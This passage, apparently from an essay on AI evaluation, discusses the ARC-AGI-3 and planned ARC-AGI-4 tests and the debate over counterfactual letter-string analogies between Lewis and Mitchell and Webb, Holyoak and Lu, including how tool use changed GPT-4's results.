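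ARC-AGI-3's hidden games use different mechanics from the public ones, and there are only 25 public games to imitate. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore unlikely to have earned its score by memorising answers, but it could still have practised on other invented games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the earlier model's result impressive and accepts that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays. He thinks the key open question is how robust that ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

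The foundation is responding by building another test. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should appear in early 2027 and will require new ideas rather than new uses of known ones. Its designers will need people who can come up with such ideas, and the two-solver rule may be harder to satisfy if fewer people succeed.

### Changing a familiar task

Other studies alter familiar puzzles, and the originals serve as the source set that the ARC-AGI tests lack. Letter-string analogies are the best-known example. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, most people say that *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

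A researcher can make the puzzle unfamiliar by reordering the alphabet so that it begins *x y l k w b f*. If *x y l k* changes to *x y l w*, then *y l k w* should change to *y l k b*. The rule is the same as before, but a model can no longer rely on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. One can then compare how much accuracy people and models lose when only one thing changes, as with the new SQuAD test sets.

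Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell made this comparison in 2024, testing people and three of OpenAI's GPT models. People's accuracy stayed high on the altered problems, while the models' fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models' skill at analogies was less general than people's. They were responding to Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who had reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on many analogy problems, including ones that used the ordinary alphabet.

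Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also require finding each letter's place in an unfamiliar list, and that language models of the time were bad at this kind of counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. They interpreted the earlier failures with the reordered alphabet as a weakness in counting, not in analogy.

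The human scores can't settle this disagreement. They show that the altered problems are solvable and that people do only slightly worse on them, so the models' drop was a real failure of some kind. But people can run a finger along a printed alphabet, and a model without tools has nothing equivalent. The code may have given GPT-4 only the same help, or it may have done some of the reasoning, although the model still had to recognise that it needed to look up the next letter. Testing people with the alphabet hidden after a short look would show how much they depend on checking it. The models in this dispute are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.
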